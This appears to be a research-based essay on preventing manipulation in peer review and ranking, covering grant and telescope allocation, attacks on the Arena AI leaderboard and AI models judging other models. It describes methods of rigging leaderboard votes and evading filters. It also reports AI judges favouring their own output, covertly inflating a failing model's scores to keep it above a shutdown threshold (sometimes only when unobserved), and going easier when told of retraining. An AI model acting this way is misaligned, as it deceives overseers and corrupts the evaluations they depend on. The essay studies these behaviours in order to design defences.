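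The neighbours' rankings helped predict which businesses would gain most from a grant. The average business earned 9.4% a month on its grant, but those the neighbours had ranked in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* adds that the rankings also improved on predictions from facts such as age, education and household size. The top third by those facts alone earned 13.6% a month, while the top third by facts and rankings together earned 38%.

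The researchers told some randomly chosen groups that the person with the highest average rank would get extra lottery tickets. Accuracy in those groups fell by roughly a third, as people favoured their friends and relatives. Two thirds of the participants had a close friend or family member in their group.

The researchers also paid half the participants according to peer prediction. A truthful person could expect to earn about $1.70, or two thirds of a day's wage. When the rankings affected the lottery, these payments more than doubled the accuracy of the reports. Letting neighbours see each other's rankings doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake but did little when the grant was at stake, perhaps because people worried as much about offending a friend as about looking dishonest.

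The main results held when Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, changed the treatment of outliers and several other choices in the analysis. An earlier working paper, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), used participants' beliefs to estimate that truthful answers maximised their expected pay.

Why the payments worked is less clear. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, the researchers told the paid participants to be honest in order to earn the reward. Participants may have believed this without working out the payment rule. If so, the rule might work less well on people who look for loopholes in it.

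The favours were also worth so little that a small payment could outweigh them. If a high ranking raised a friend's chance of the $100 grant by five percentage points, it was worth $5 to the friend, and probably less to the person doing the ranking. With a $100,000 research grant, the same five points would be worth $5,000, and a payment of $1.70 would be unlikely to matter.

### Telescope time for good predictions

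Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed rewarding reviewers with telescope time. Merrifield, an astronomer, had 113 applications to assess for the European Southern Observatory. He and Saari, a mathematician, suggested sending each applicant a few of the other applications to rank. Applicants would rank them as they thought the community would, not by their own preferences. Anyone who didn't return a ranking would have their own application dropped from consideration.

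The organiser combines the rankings into one list and compares each applicant's ranking of m applications with the order of the same m on that list:

Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in position) / (m²/2, rounded down)

A ranking that matches the list gets a Q of 1, and one in reverse order gets 0. For a simulated contest with 100 applicants, Merrifield and Saari suggested moving applicants with a Q above 0.6 up the list and those with a Q below 0.3 down it, by at most ten places. The simulated reviewers couldn't tell apart applications within ten places of each other, so the reward would rarely override a clear difference in quality.

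The dishonest reviewers in the simulation were easy to identify from Q, but they had reversed their whole ranking. A subtler saboteur who ranks eight applications might move one rival from third place to last and leave the others in the expected order. The rival is then five places out and five other applications are each one place out, so Q is 1 − 10/32, or 0.69, which could still earn the reward.

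Real people can learn subtler ways to manipulate a ranking. Olckers and Walsh report that subjects in Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment often began by reversing their rankings, which did not help them. After some hints and a few practice rounds against honest computer players, most learned to put their closest rivals at the bottom and their most distant ones at the top.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) piloted the scheme in its sensor research programme. Applicants whose rankings agreed with the consensus received bonus points for their own proposals. Aziz and colleagues object that this rewards people for guessing what others think. They compare it to the economist John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick.

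The problem is worst for a reviewer with an unusual opinion. Suppose 90% of applications are good and reviewers judge correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks an application is poor is probably mistaken, and should expect a second reviewer to call it good 62% of the time. A bonus for agreement therefore pays the first reviewer to say "good". The payment rule with the subtraction avoids this because 62% is below the 74% of applications that the second reviewer calls good in general. Saying "good" would lose the first reviewer about 12 cents on average, and saying "poor" would gain about 12 cents.

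Merrifield and Saari themselves worried most that reviewers would avoid supporting long shots and drive the process towards "conservative mediocrity". They proposed telling everyone to favour exciting, speculative work, so that each reviewer would expect the others to favour it too. This might help with obvious long shots, but it would not help a reviewer who has spotted a flaw, or a strength, that the others will miss.

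Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, add that the best predictors may not have the best projects. The ten-place limit keeps that unfairness small. Aziz and colleagues admit that dropping the reward altogether might be worse, because applicants would then have a reason to mark down their rivals and no incentive to offset it.

### Applicants as reviewers, 2014 to 2026

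Observatories have since adopted review by applicants more readily than the reward. The Gemini Observatory tried using applicants as reviewers in 2014, with volunteers from Canadian-led teams. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the applicants' ranking and the usual committee's grades. The programs that the committee rated highest did not take part, so the trial could not show whether applicants recognise the best work. Gemini then used applicants as reviewers for a quick-response scheme. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) reports that the scheme could use at most 10% of Gemini's telescope time.

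ALMA has gone much further, using applicants to review most of its proposals since 2021 and nearly all since 2022. As Merrifield and Saari suggested, it rejects a proposal if the team's reviewer does not finish the assigned reviews, but it ranks proposals by the reviewers' rankings alone, without a bonus for agreement. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared this system with ALMA's earlier expert panels, covering more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. The two systems ranked regions, career stages and types of observation in broadly the same way.

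The comparison also offers some indirect evidence about sabotage, because if many applicants were pushing good rivals to the bottom, they should disagree with each other more than panel members did. Carpenter and Corvillón found large disagreements in both systems before discussion and concluded that these reflect real differences of opinion, not the use of applicants as reviewers. But a few saboteurs would hardly change the overall level of disagreement. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names when it changed the reviewers, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

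A single ALMA reviewer has little to gain from sabotage in any case, because each ranks only ten of about 1,600 proposals, or less than 1%. Carelessness may be the bigger problem. The threat of rejection makes people submit their reviews but doesn't ensure that the reviews are good. In the 2025 round, reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews as low in quality, which would be about 1,600 reviews.

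Funders have less experience. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, recently had applicants review each other's proposals while a panel assessed the same 140 proposals in the usual way. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trial. The University of Sheffield's *How to speed up peer review* reports that using applicants more than doubled the speed of reviewing. The two methods chose some of the same proposals, but honest panels also disagree with each other, so the differences don't show which method chose better.

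The trial was also a weak test of whether applicants score honestly. According to Wonkhe's *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*, a proposal could win funding through either method, so an applicant marked down by a rival could still win through the panel, and the rival could too. Applicants might score less honestly if their scores alone decided who got the money.

### Friends and deals between groups

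None of these methods fully stops people from helping their friends. Under a partition, Ben can still give an undeserved 10 to a friend in the other group without hurting his own chances. An organiser who knows about the friendship can put them in the same group, where neither can judge the other. If the organiser doesn't know, using more groups can make it more likely that the friends are separated and able to judge each other. With 100 contestants, two friends land in different groups about half the time if there are two equal groups, and 91% of the time if there are ten. Assigning reviews at random would at least make it less likely that one friend reviews the other.

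Deals are more damaging, because both people gain. In the contest at the start of this section, Ben and Eva each came second in their group. Suppose every judge had given each design its average score, and Ben and Eva now agree to help each other. Eva gives Ben a 10 and Ana a 0, which raises Ben's average to 8.67 and cuts Ana's to 6. Ben gives Eva a 10 and Dev a 0, which raises Eva's average to 6.67 and cuts Dev's to 4. Ben and Eva win both prizes, although neither could have gained anything alone.

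Olckers and Walsh cite a proof by Alon and colleagues that no mechanism can both resist groups of this kind and perform well when the number of winners is fixed. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, since raters who can talk to each other can agree to base their reports on a signal such as the length of the title. An audit can expose a false report whatever its motive, but only if the auditor can find out the truth.

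An organiser can sometimes set the rewards so that people lose by doing each other favours. Olckers and Walsh describe a scheme for distributing aid in which two neighbours report on each other. If both say that both are poor, they split the money. If they agree that only one is poor, that person gets all of it. A poor person who falsely calls a rich neighbour poor therefore gives up half the money, though two neighbours who really are poor also get only half each.

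## Protecting public AI leaderboards built on pairwise votes

Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, lets anybody judge, whereas conferences and funders know who their reviewers are. Companies also gain publicity when their models rank high on the site. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

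### How Arena works in 2026

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings, and people may vote as often as they like. The site draws new models after every vote. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, with extra terms for factors such as answer style.

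Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Public models usually have equal chances of being in a battle, but Arena may show new and leading models more often. It reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores.

Since May 2026 the leaderboards have also included votes from people who came to chat with a single model. Arena turns 10% of those chats into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each bias. For example, if left-hand answers won 52% of battles between equally good models, the term for position would be worth 14 points. Arena can only correct for what it records, such as an answer's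 position, and it may not know which voters work for an AI company.

Arena has become a large business. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the revenue comes from selling detailed analyses of models' performance to AI developers and other companies. Arena's customers therefore include companies that it ranks. This gives outsiders a good reason to check the rankings themselves, although it isn't evidence of favouritism.

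On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its main text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, and the tenth model had 1,501. These gaps are small enough that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts voters will prefer the leader to the runner-up only 51% of the time, and to the tenth model 54% of the time.

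### How many votes a lead is worth

Suppose a model has taken part in n battles against equally strong opponents and won half of them. Adding k dishonest wins raises its win rate from one half to (n/2 + k)/(n + k), an increase of about k/(2n). Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 6.95 rating points, so the score rises by

shift ≈ 695 × k/(2n) ≈ 347k/n

For a model with 27,000 votes, about 160 dishonest votes would cancel a two-point lead, and about 545 would cancel a seven-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's. Leaderboards for narrower categories take fewer votes to move. On the same day in November, Arena showed Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by one point for software and IT questions, a category with a third of the votes. If a third of the model's 27,000 votes were in that category, about 26 dishonest votes would cancel that lead.

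The formula assumes that every dishonest vote gets past Arena's checks, that the other models' scores don't change, and that the model wins about half its battles. A model that wins 70% of its battles gains only about 248/n points from a dishonest win, because it would probably have won anyway, but loses about 579/n from a dishonest defeat. Lowering a strong model's score therefore takes less than half as many dishonest votes as raising it by the same amount.

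Arena's margins of error don't protect against vote manipulation. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, an outside copy of the leaderboard, gives margins of ±6 points for models with 12,000 to 13,000 votes. This matches the 95% margin that chance alone should produce, about 681/√n for n votes, which falls to ±4 at 27,000 votes. An attacker could reverse a two-point lead without making either score look odd.

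To shift a model's score by its full margin of error, an attacker needs about 1.96√n votes, where n is the number of votes the model has. That is about 320 votes (1.2%) for a model with 27,000, and 1,960 (0.2%) for a model with a million. More votes make the score harder to move, but they also narrow the margin, so a smaller share of dishonest votes can push the score outside it. The margin measures random variation in who votes and is calculated as if every vote were honest.

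Removing votes can also change a ranking. Researchers reported in 2025 that dropping a handful of votes could change which model came first. This is unsurprising when two models are almost level. If each has n votes, deleting one of the leader's wins over the runner-up lowers the leader by 347/n points and raises the runner-up by the same amount. With 27,000 votes each, the gap shrinks by 0.026 points, so two deletions erase a lead of 0.05 points. The deleted votes have to be exactly the right ones, since removing a random handful would hardly matter. But any filter that removes suspicious votes may change which model is first when the lead is this small, so a site should settle its filtering rules before it sees their effect on the ranking.

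### Two simulated attacks

Hiding model names protects a leaderboard less than it seems to, because models' answers have recognisable patterns. Two research teams showed in 2025 that a determined attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer. Both teams warned Arena in 2024 and tested their attacks on offline copies of its voting records, so the attacks did not affect the real leaderboard.

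In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who recognises the target model 95% of the time and votes only when it seems to be present.

| Change in the target's rank | Dishonest votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
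| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column shows the work involved better than the roughly one thousand votes cited in the paper's summary. With 129 models, any one appears in only about 1.6% of battles, so the attacker has to start more than 60 battles for each useful vote. A new or leading model that Arena shows more often would be an easier target. Models near the bottom of the table needed only about 30% as many votes as those near the top, partly because they had fewer existing votes.

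Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for attackers to use battles that don't include their target model. Because the Bradley–Terry model links all the scores, a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by lowering the model just above it. With 20,000 new votes, attackers who used every battle raised their targets by about ten places on average, compared with about four for those who voted only for the target. Some rankings improved after just hundreds of votes. In one set of tests, the attack still raised targets by five or six places when they never appeared in a battle.

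Honest votes did not undo the attack either. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 of them, the target model lost only about one of the places it had gained.

The target in these tests rose ten places, but only from 92nd to 82nd, and we can infer little from that about how hard it is to reach first place. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, with 25 models, about 23,000 earlier votes, and an attacker who sometimes mistook one model for another. An attacker with the full voting records raised the target about five places on average, and one who could see only the public scores raised it about three.

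### What the defences cost an attacker

The simulations left out Arena's live defences, so they show what the ranking method allows, and a real attacker would need more effort. Huang and colleagues estimate that effort in money:

cost = (accounts needed × price of an account) + (actions × cost of each action) + cost of learning to recognise the target

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and the whole attack costs about $440. Arena can raise the first term by requiring logins and limiting what each account can do. This alone may not add much to the cost. If each account could start 100 battles, the 35,000 battles in the first row of the table would take 350 accounts, or $350 at a dollar each. Accounts tied to a phone number would cost the attacker more, but some honest visitors would leave rather than give their number.

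Ignoring votes on repeated requests would raise the attacker's costs, because each vote would need a fresh request. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost at about $2.20 per action, or $77,000 for the same 35,000 battles. The real figure may be lower, since Min and colleagues could still recognise models from their answers to requests they had not prepared for. A large AI company could easily afford $77,000, so this defence is better at stopping enthusiasts than developers.

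Screening voters also has limits. Huang and colleagues propose comparing each person's votes with those of ordinary users, which quickly exposes an attacker who votes at random in battles that don't include the target model. An attacker who follows the public ranking in those battles looks normal. To catch this kind of attacker, Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copies them votes differently from honest people. But every reader of the leaderboard would see the wrong scores too, and the more noise Arena added, the more models would appear in the wrong order. Many of the leading models are separated by seven points or less, so even a little noise would often change the ranking.

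Min and colleagues tested three defences, and none of them stopped the attack completely. Suspending people who gave the same response repeatedly removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack, but an attacker can vary the responses. A screening test like Huang and colleagues' caught some attackers, but once they mixed in ordinary votes, it caught only about 20% of them and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

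The third defence threw out votes against a clear favourite. In its strictest form, it discarded any result that had less than a 30% chance under the existing scores. The target still rose six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest form. This filter would also distort a leaderboard where every vote is honest. If voters prefer one model to another 75% of the time, 100 battles produce 25 upsets. Deleting the upsets leaves a record of 75 to 0, which makes the favourite look far stronger than it is. Weighting reviewers by their agreement with the panel has the same fault.

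Before Huang and colleagues contacted it, Arena already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and some detection of malicious users. It was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests when they published. Its changelog records further steps. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it started applying its other filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and reported that the rankings barely changed. In March, it restricted voting on videos to the person who wrote the request, so members of an organised group can no longer easily vote on the same pair.

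Outsiders can't easily check how well the filters work. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but the April 2026 policy refers to releasing "a fraction" of the site's data. Withholding some data is reasonable, because attackers with the full voting records did better in the simulations than those without. Arena could give an independent auditor the complete records, including which account cast each vote, and publish them more widely once the models in them are out of date.

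### Evidence of actual rigging

The two studies show that the leaderboard is vulnerable in principle, but they contain no evidence that anybody has rigged it. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts. That is reassuring, but it only covers the period up to early 2025, and Arena wouldn't know about an attacker who got past its filters. Its discovery of unusual voters, whom it began filtering out in September 2025, also leaves the question open, because Arena described their votes as arbitrary, which sounds more like careless clicking than an attempt to rig the rankings.

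An auditor could look for accounts that vote for one model far too often. Arena assigns the models, so a voter can't innocently end up judging only battles that one model deserves to win. If honest voters prefer a model 60% of the time, the chance that one of them picks it in 40 battles out of 40 is about one in 750 million. But the chance of picking it in ten out of ten is 0.6%, so about 6,000 in a million honest voters would do so by luck. The auditor therefore needs a long record for each account. Even a long record can't distinguish a dishonest fan from someone who sincerely loves the model's style.

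A patient company could avoid leaving long voting records by spreading the votes across its employees. If its model appears in one battle in 50, casting the 545 votes needed to overcome a seven-point lead would take about 27,000 battles. A thousand employees could do this with 27 battles each, casting on average about one vote for the company's model per two employees. No test of individual voters would detect this, and the plan would be more likely to fail because an employee told a journalist.

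### Entering many models and keeping the best

A developer can also improve its leaderboard position without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena for undisclosed private tests that let a few companies try several versions of a model and withdraw the scores they disliked.

A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone. A score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points (347/√1,000). If the company tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 17 points, too high. In November 2026, 17 points would have lifted the fifth model on the text leaderboard into second place.

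The criticism came soon after an embarrassment over Meta's Llama 4. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the model that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena defended its integrity and called one of the paper's claims unsupported by evidence. It said some companies' models appeared more often because it shows the best models more, whoever makes them, and the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. That policy is reasonable for visitors, who want good answers, but it is irrelevant to the advantage of choosing the highest of ten scores.

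Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its testing is complete. Two newer rules limit the damage. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. These later votes remove most of the error from a lucky early score. For example, if 1,000 early votes put a model 17 points too high and 12,000 later ones are accurate, the combined score is only 1.3 points too high.

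Even with fresh votes, the developer still has the advantage of having learned what Arena's visitors like. Arena also shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models. A company that tests ten versions will find the one that suits these voters best, and its higher score will reflect a real preference among them. That version may not be more useful, though, because voters may reward answers that are merely pleasing. Arena could help readers judge by publishing, beside each score, how many versions the developer had tested.

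### What carries over from peer review

A pairwise voter can't exaggerate a score as Ana did on the footbridge panel. The most harm a voter can do with one vote is pick the wrong winner, and the vote counts the same however large the voter thinks the difference between the two answers is. A dishonest voter can choose only which way to vote, how many times, and in which battles. The number of votes matters most on Arena, because a visitor can vote all day, while a judge gives each entry only one score. Repeated voting can therefore have a similar effect to exaggerating a score.

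Trimmed means and medians don't transfer directly to pairwise votes, because every vote is at one end of the scale and none is more extreme than another. A median would be worse than a trimmed mean, since it would treat a model that wins 51% of the time the same as one that wins 99%. The closest equivalent is a limit on each person's total influence. For example, Arena could count at most 50 votes a month from each account. This would discard some honest votes from its most active visitors. An attacker could also open more accounts, so the limit only works together with a login that is hard to duplicate.

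Compensatory voting is much harder on Arena than on a forum. A LessWrong reader who thinks a comment has too much karma can vote it down at once, but an Arena visitor who thinks the top-ranked model is overrated doesn't know when it is one of the two models on the screen. Visitors who learn to recognise the model can compensate, but slowly. Cancelling 100 dishonest votes takes about 100 opposing votes, which means about 5,000 battles if the model appears in one battle in 50. Arena can therefore show its scores to everyone with little risk that people will vote to offset them. But honest voters also can't do much to correct a rigged score, so the site has to correct it.

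Random assignment also works well for leaderboards, and Arena already uses it. Conferences had to cap the chance that a reviewer gets a particular paper, but an Arena visitor already has only a small chance of being shown any particular model. Arena weakens this protection slightly whenever it shows the leading models more often.

Arena's greatest advantage over a conference is that most of its voters are not contestants. Arena reports more than 10 million users a month, and few of them can work for an AI developer. A conference needs its authors as reviewers, but Arena could ask voters where they work and ignore all votes from AI companies' employees. That would include their votes on battles between other companies' models, since lowering a rival's rating also helps their employer. Like conference rules on conflicts of interest, this would work only on people who answer truthfully. It would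 also miss fans, investors and anyone a company had paid.

Audits are harder to adapt, because visitors ask their own questions and Arena often has no correct answer to check their votes against. Paying people for agreement would again reward guessing what is popular. Measuring behaviour may work better. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks. It uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent made or ask it to try again. Somebody could fake those signals, but that would usually take more work than clicking on a winner.

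Arena can also reduce the reward for a tiny lead. In November it gave third and fourth place to two models that both had 1,512 points. It could instead rank each model by counting only the models that are clearly ahead of it. If every leading model had 27,000 votes, a clear lead would be more than about six points. Gemini 4 Neon, Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5 would then share third place. Six extra points would currently lift Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth to third, but under this rule it would be third with or without them. But the rule would create new incentives to gain a few points near the boundaries between ranks. Claude Fable 5, with 1,504 points, would be fifth, and two more points would bring it level with the three models in third. Publishing scores and margins without rank numbers would avoid that problem, but journalists would probably number the models anyway.

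## Using AI models as judges of other AI models

Human votes are slow to collect, so many developers have AI models grade other models' answers. The best judges are often among the models being compared, so contestants act as judges, as they did in the T-shirt contests. Like a human contestant, a model may favour its own answers or mark down its rivals. But a model's behaviour is easier to study than a person's, because an organiser can give fresh copies of the model the same answers many times and change one detail at a time.

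### Measuring self-preference

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service. Three AI judges opened the files each model had produced and scored each result from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. The researchers removed the models' names, but a judge might still have recognised its own style.

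To measure how far a judge favours itself, they calculate

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for the other models) − (other judges' score for that model − other judges' score for the other models)

where each score is an average. The subtraction inside the first bracket removes the judge's general strictness, because a judge who takes two points off everybody leaves the gap unchanged. Subtracting the second bracket removes real quality, because if the model's work is better, the other judges should see a gap too.

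GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other eight models about 5.05, a gap of 2.85. The other two judges gave it about 8.11 and the other eight models 6.09, a gap of 2.02. The difference between these gaps, 0.83 points, is GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference, and it was enough to affect first place. Grok 4.5's self-preference was only 0.11 points.

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
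|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Mean | 8.04 | 7.61 |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first. It gave itself a slightly lower score than the other judges gave it, but came out ahead by scoring its rival low. Ignoring self-ratings, a common precaution, would have made matters worse by widening GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from 0.42 points to 0.49. Taking the median of the three judges' averages would have put Claude Opus 5 first, by 8.15 to 8.01.

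A wider spread of scores doesn't explain the apparent self-preference in this case. A judge that spreads its scores more widely than the others can also seem to favour itself if its own work is strong, but the other judges rated Claude Opus 5 just as highly, so a wider spread would have helped it too. An honest difference in standards is harder to rule out. The panel reported overclaiming in 33% of its assessments of Claude Opus 5's work and 6% of its assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge that gave overclaiming a lot of weight could sincerely prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work, although GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges that reported the overclaiming. No human scored any of the work, so nobody knows which judge was closest to a scientist's opinion.

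### Judges from the same family

GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company, second of the nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Removing contestants from a panel may therefore not be enough if related models stay on it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For 194 requests, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, but never judged its own answers.

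Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, giving them an average of 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges did. The comparison with other judges is needed because a judge's support for its own family also depends on how good the answers are. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 50%, so on these figures alone only the Qwen judge looks biased. But the other judges gave Qwen's answers 54% and Yi's 42%, because Qwen's answers were better, so both judges favoured their own family by about eight points.

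Adjusting for blind human judgements of the answers did not reduce the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Familiarity may explain much of it. Each word or part of a word in a same-family answer was, on average, about twice as probable to the judge as in other answers, and adjusting for this predictability cut the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, since good writing might also be easier for a judge to predict.

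Replacing a panel balanced across the four families with a panel that had one judge from a candidate's family changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Family preference may not explain all of this, because any change of judges will alter some close results. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

The order of the answers mattered too. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. A judge that ignored order and picked one of the answers with probability p each time would pick different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge picked different winners 79% of the time, so it must often have chosen by position.

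Awuni and colleagues recommend five checks for anyone using such a panel:

- Measure family preference by comparing different judges' support for the same candidate.
- Don't let one candidate's family dominate the panel.
- Judge every pair in both orders, and report how often the winner changes.
- Record how predictable each answer was to each judge.
- Report how the results change with the composition of the panel.

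### Twelve models marking each other

In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers left self-ratings out of the ranking. They also used two existing tests with known answers to check whether the models could recognise correct work. On one of them, TruthfulQA, a model's score from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the score it gave itself. The evidence is weaker for the models' own questions, where peer scores had a correlation of 0.52 with one researcher's ratings of a sample of the answers.

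Higher-ranked models tended to give lower scores, with a correlation of −0.685. Margalit and colleagues warn that 12 models are too few to show that better models are inherently harsher judges. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because models don't score their own answers and so the best model never scores the best answers. Suppose three models deserve 9, 8 and 7, and all of them score accurately. The best model gives an average of 7.5 and the worst gives 8.5. The effect is much smaller with 12 models, where being one point better lowers the average score a model gives by only 0.09.

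Skilled designers at Threadless marked down strong rivals, which could produce a similar pattern, but these models had no prize to win. Margalit and colleagues call them "prompted evaluators rather than strategic optimizers". They add that leaving out self-ratings doesn't make the selection impartial, since a model can still improve its rank by marking down its competitors. They suggest that if developers began training models to do well in such rankings, organisers might need to split the models into groups that judge each other, as some peer contests do.

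### Favouring a style or trying to win

A model that favours its own style may not be voting strategically. Its vote may be biased but sincere, like that of a reviewer who admires the kind of paper they write. A strategic judge's votes should depend on what is at stake, so researchers can test for strategic voting by keeping the answers the same and changing only what they tell the judge about the consequences.

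In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether three AI judges would label answers safe or unsafe differently if told the consequences of their scores. Some prompts mentioned no consequences. In others, they told the judge that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people. In the most striking case, a DeepSeek judge flagged 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe, down from 33.1%. The usual change was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report an average of about three percentage points, but their detailed results average 2.7 points on one set of safety tests and only 0.5 on another.

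They expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter. It generally didn't, so they attribute the leniency to a trained habit of avoiding conflict rather than to reasoning about consequences. However, a judge trying to help the graded model would also have been lenient in all three cases. Their better evidence is that a search of the DeepSeek judge's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences. This makes a deliberate plan less likely, although a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it.

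Other experiments found behaviour that looks more deliberate. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that raised a failing model's scores to keep it above a shutdown threshold. Some inflated the scores only when they appeared to be unobserved, which a preference for a certain style wouldn't explain. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five models, also found that judges favoured the model they were grading. In a further test, four models protected a human employee who stood to lose their job about as much as they protected another model, so the favouritism looks more like reluctance to cause harm than loyalty among AIs.

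A judge's own survival can also be at stake. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, faced decisions about a shutdown. They evaluated themselves alone, themselves with another model mentioned, or another model. Comparing the two kinds of self-evaluation is a useful test for strategy. If a model protected itself much more when the prompt mentioned another model, a fixed aim of surviving would be a poor explanation for the difference.

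A judge that is also a contestant has a reason to score its rivals harshly. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told debating models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On open-ended research questions, their measure of boasting, inflammatory language, flattery and attacks on rivals rose from 0.25 to 1.15. It fell to 0.55 when a neutral judge commented on the quality of each proposal. But the instructions described the debate as a zero-sum game, so the models may have been playing the part they were given. The figures also describe what the models wrote, not how they scored each other. An organiser could test for sabotage more directly by having a model score a rival's answers twice, and telling it on only one of those occasions that its own rank depends on the scores.

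### Composing a panel

The first step is to exclude contestants from judging. In K-Bench that would have left only Qwen3.8 Max, and a single judge's quirks are hard to detect. The three judges cost $997 and took 151 hours of running time in total, so each additional judge would cost roughly $330, compared with $3,649 for running the nine contestants. Alternatively, Brueckner and colleagues suggest keeping the contestants as judges but adding enough neutral judges to outnumber them, which in K-Bench would take two more judges and cost about $660. This would reduce the effect of a biased judge but not eliminate it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for Claude Opus 5 was 1.82 points below the other judges' average, which lowered Claude's mean by 0.61 on the panel of three and would lower it by 0.36 on a panel of five.

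Neutral judges may be less capable than the contestants, but they don't have to be the largest models. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of three small models from different families cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel's scores also correlated better with the ranking from human votes on Arena (0.92 against 0.82). Those models are now old, and small judges might miss errors in difficult scientific work, so the organiser should test them on such work first.

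The second step is to balance the families. If every available family has a contestant, the organiser can drop each judge's verdict on any pair that includes a relative. With four families and one judge from each, only two judges remain for each pair. Random error then rises by about 40%, unless the organiser pays for twice as many comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls again. The workload also grows quickly when every model judges every other. Margalit and colleagues' three rounds of judging took 9.4 hours, and doubling the number of models, with 35 questions from each, would require four times as many calls to the judges.

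The third step, recalculating the results with each family removed, takes almost no extra work because the scores already exist, but it may leave the organiser without a clear winner. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's scores swaps first and second place on K-Bench, and the honest course is to publish both orders.

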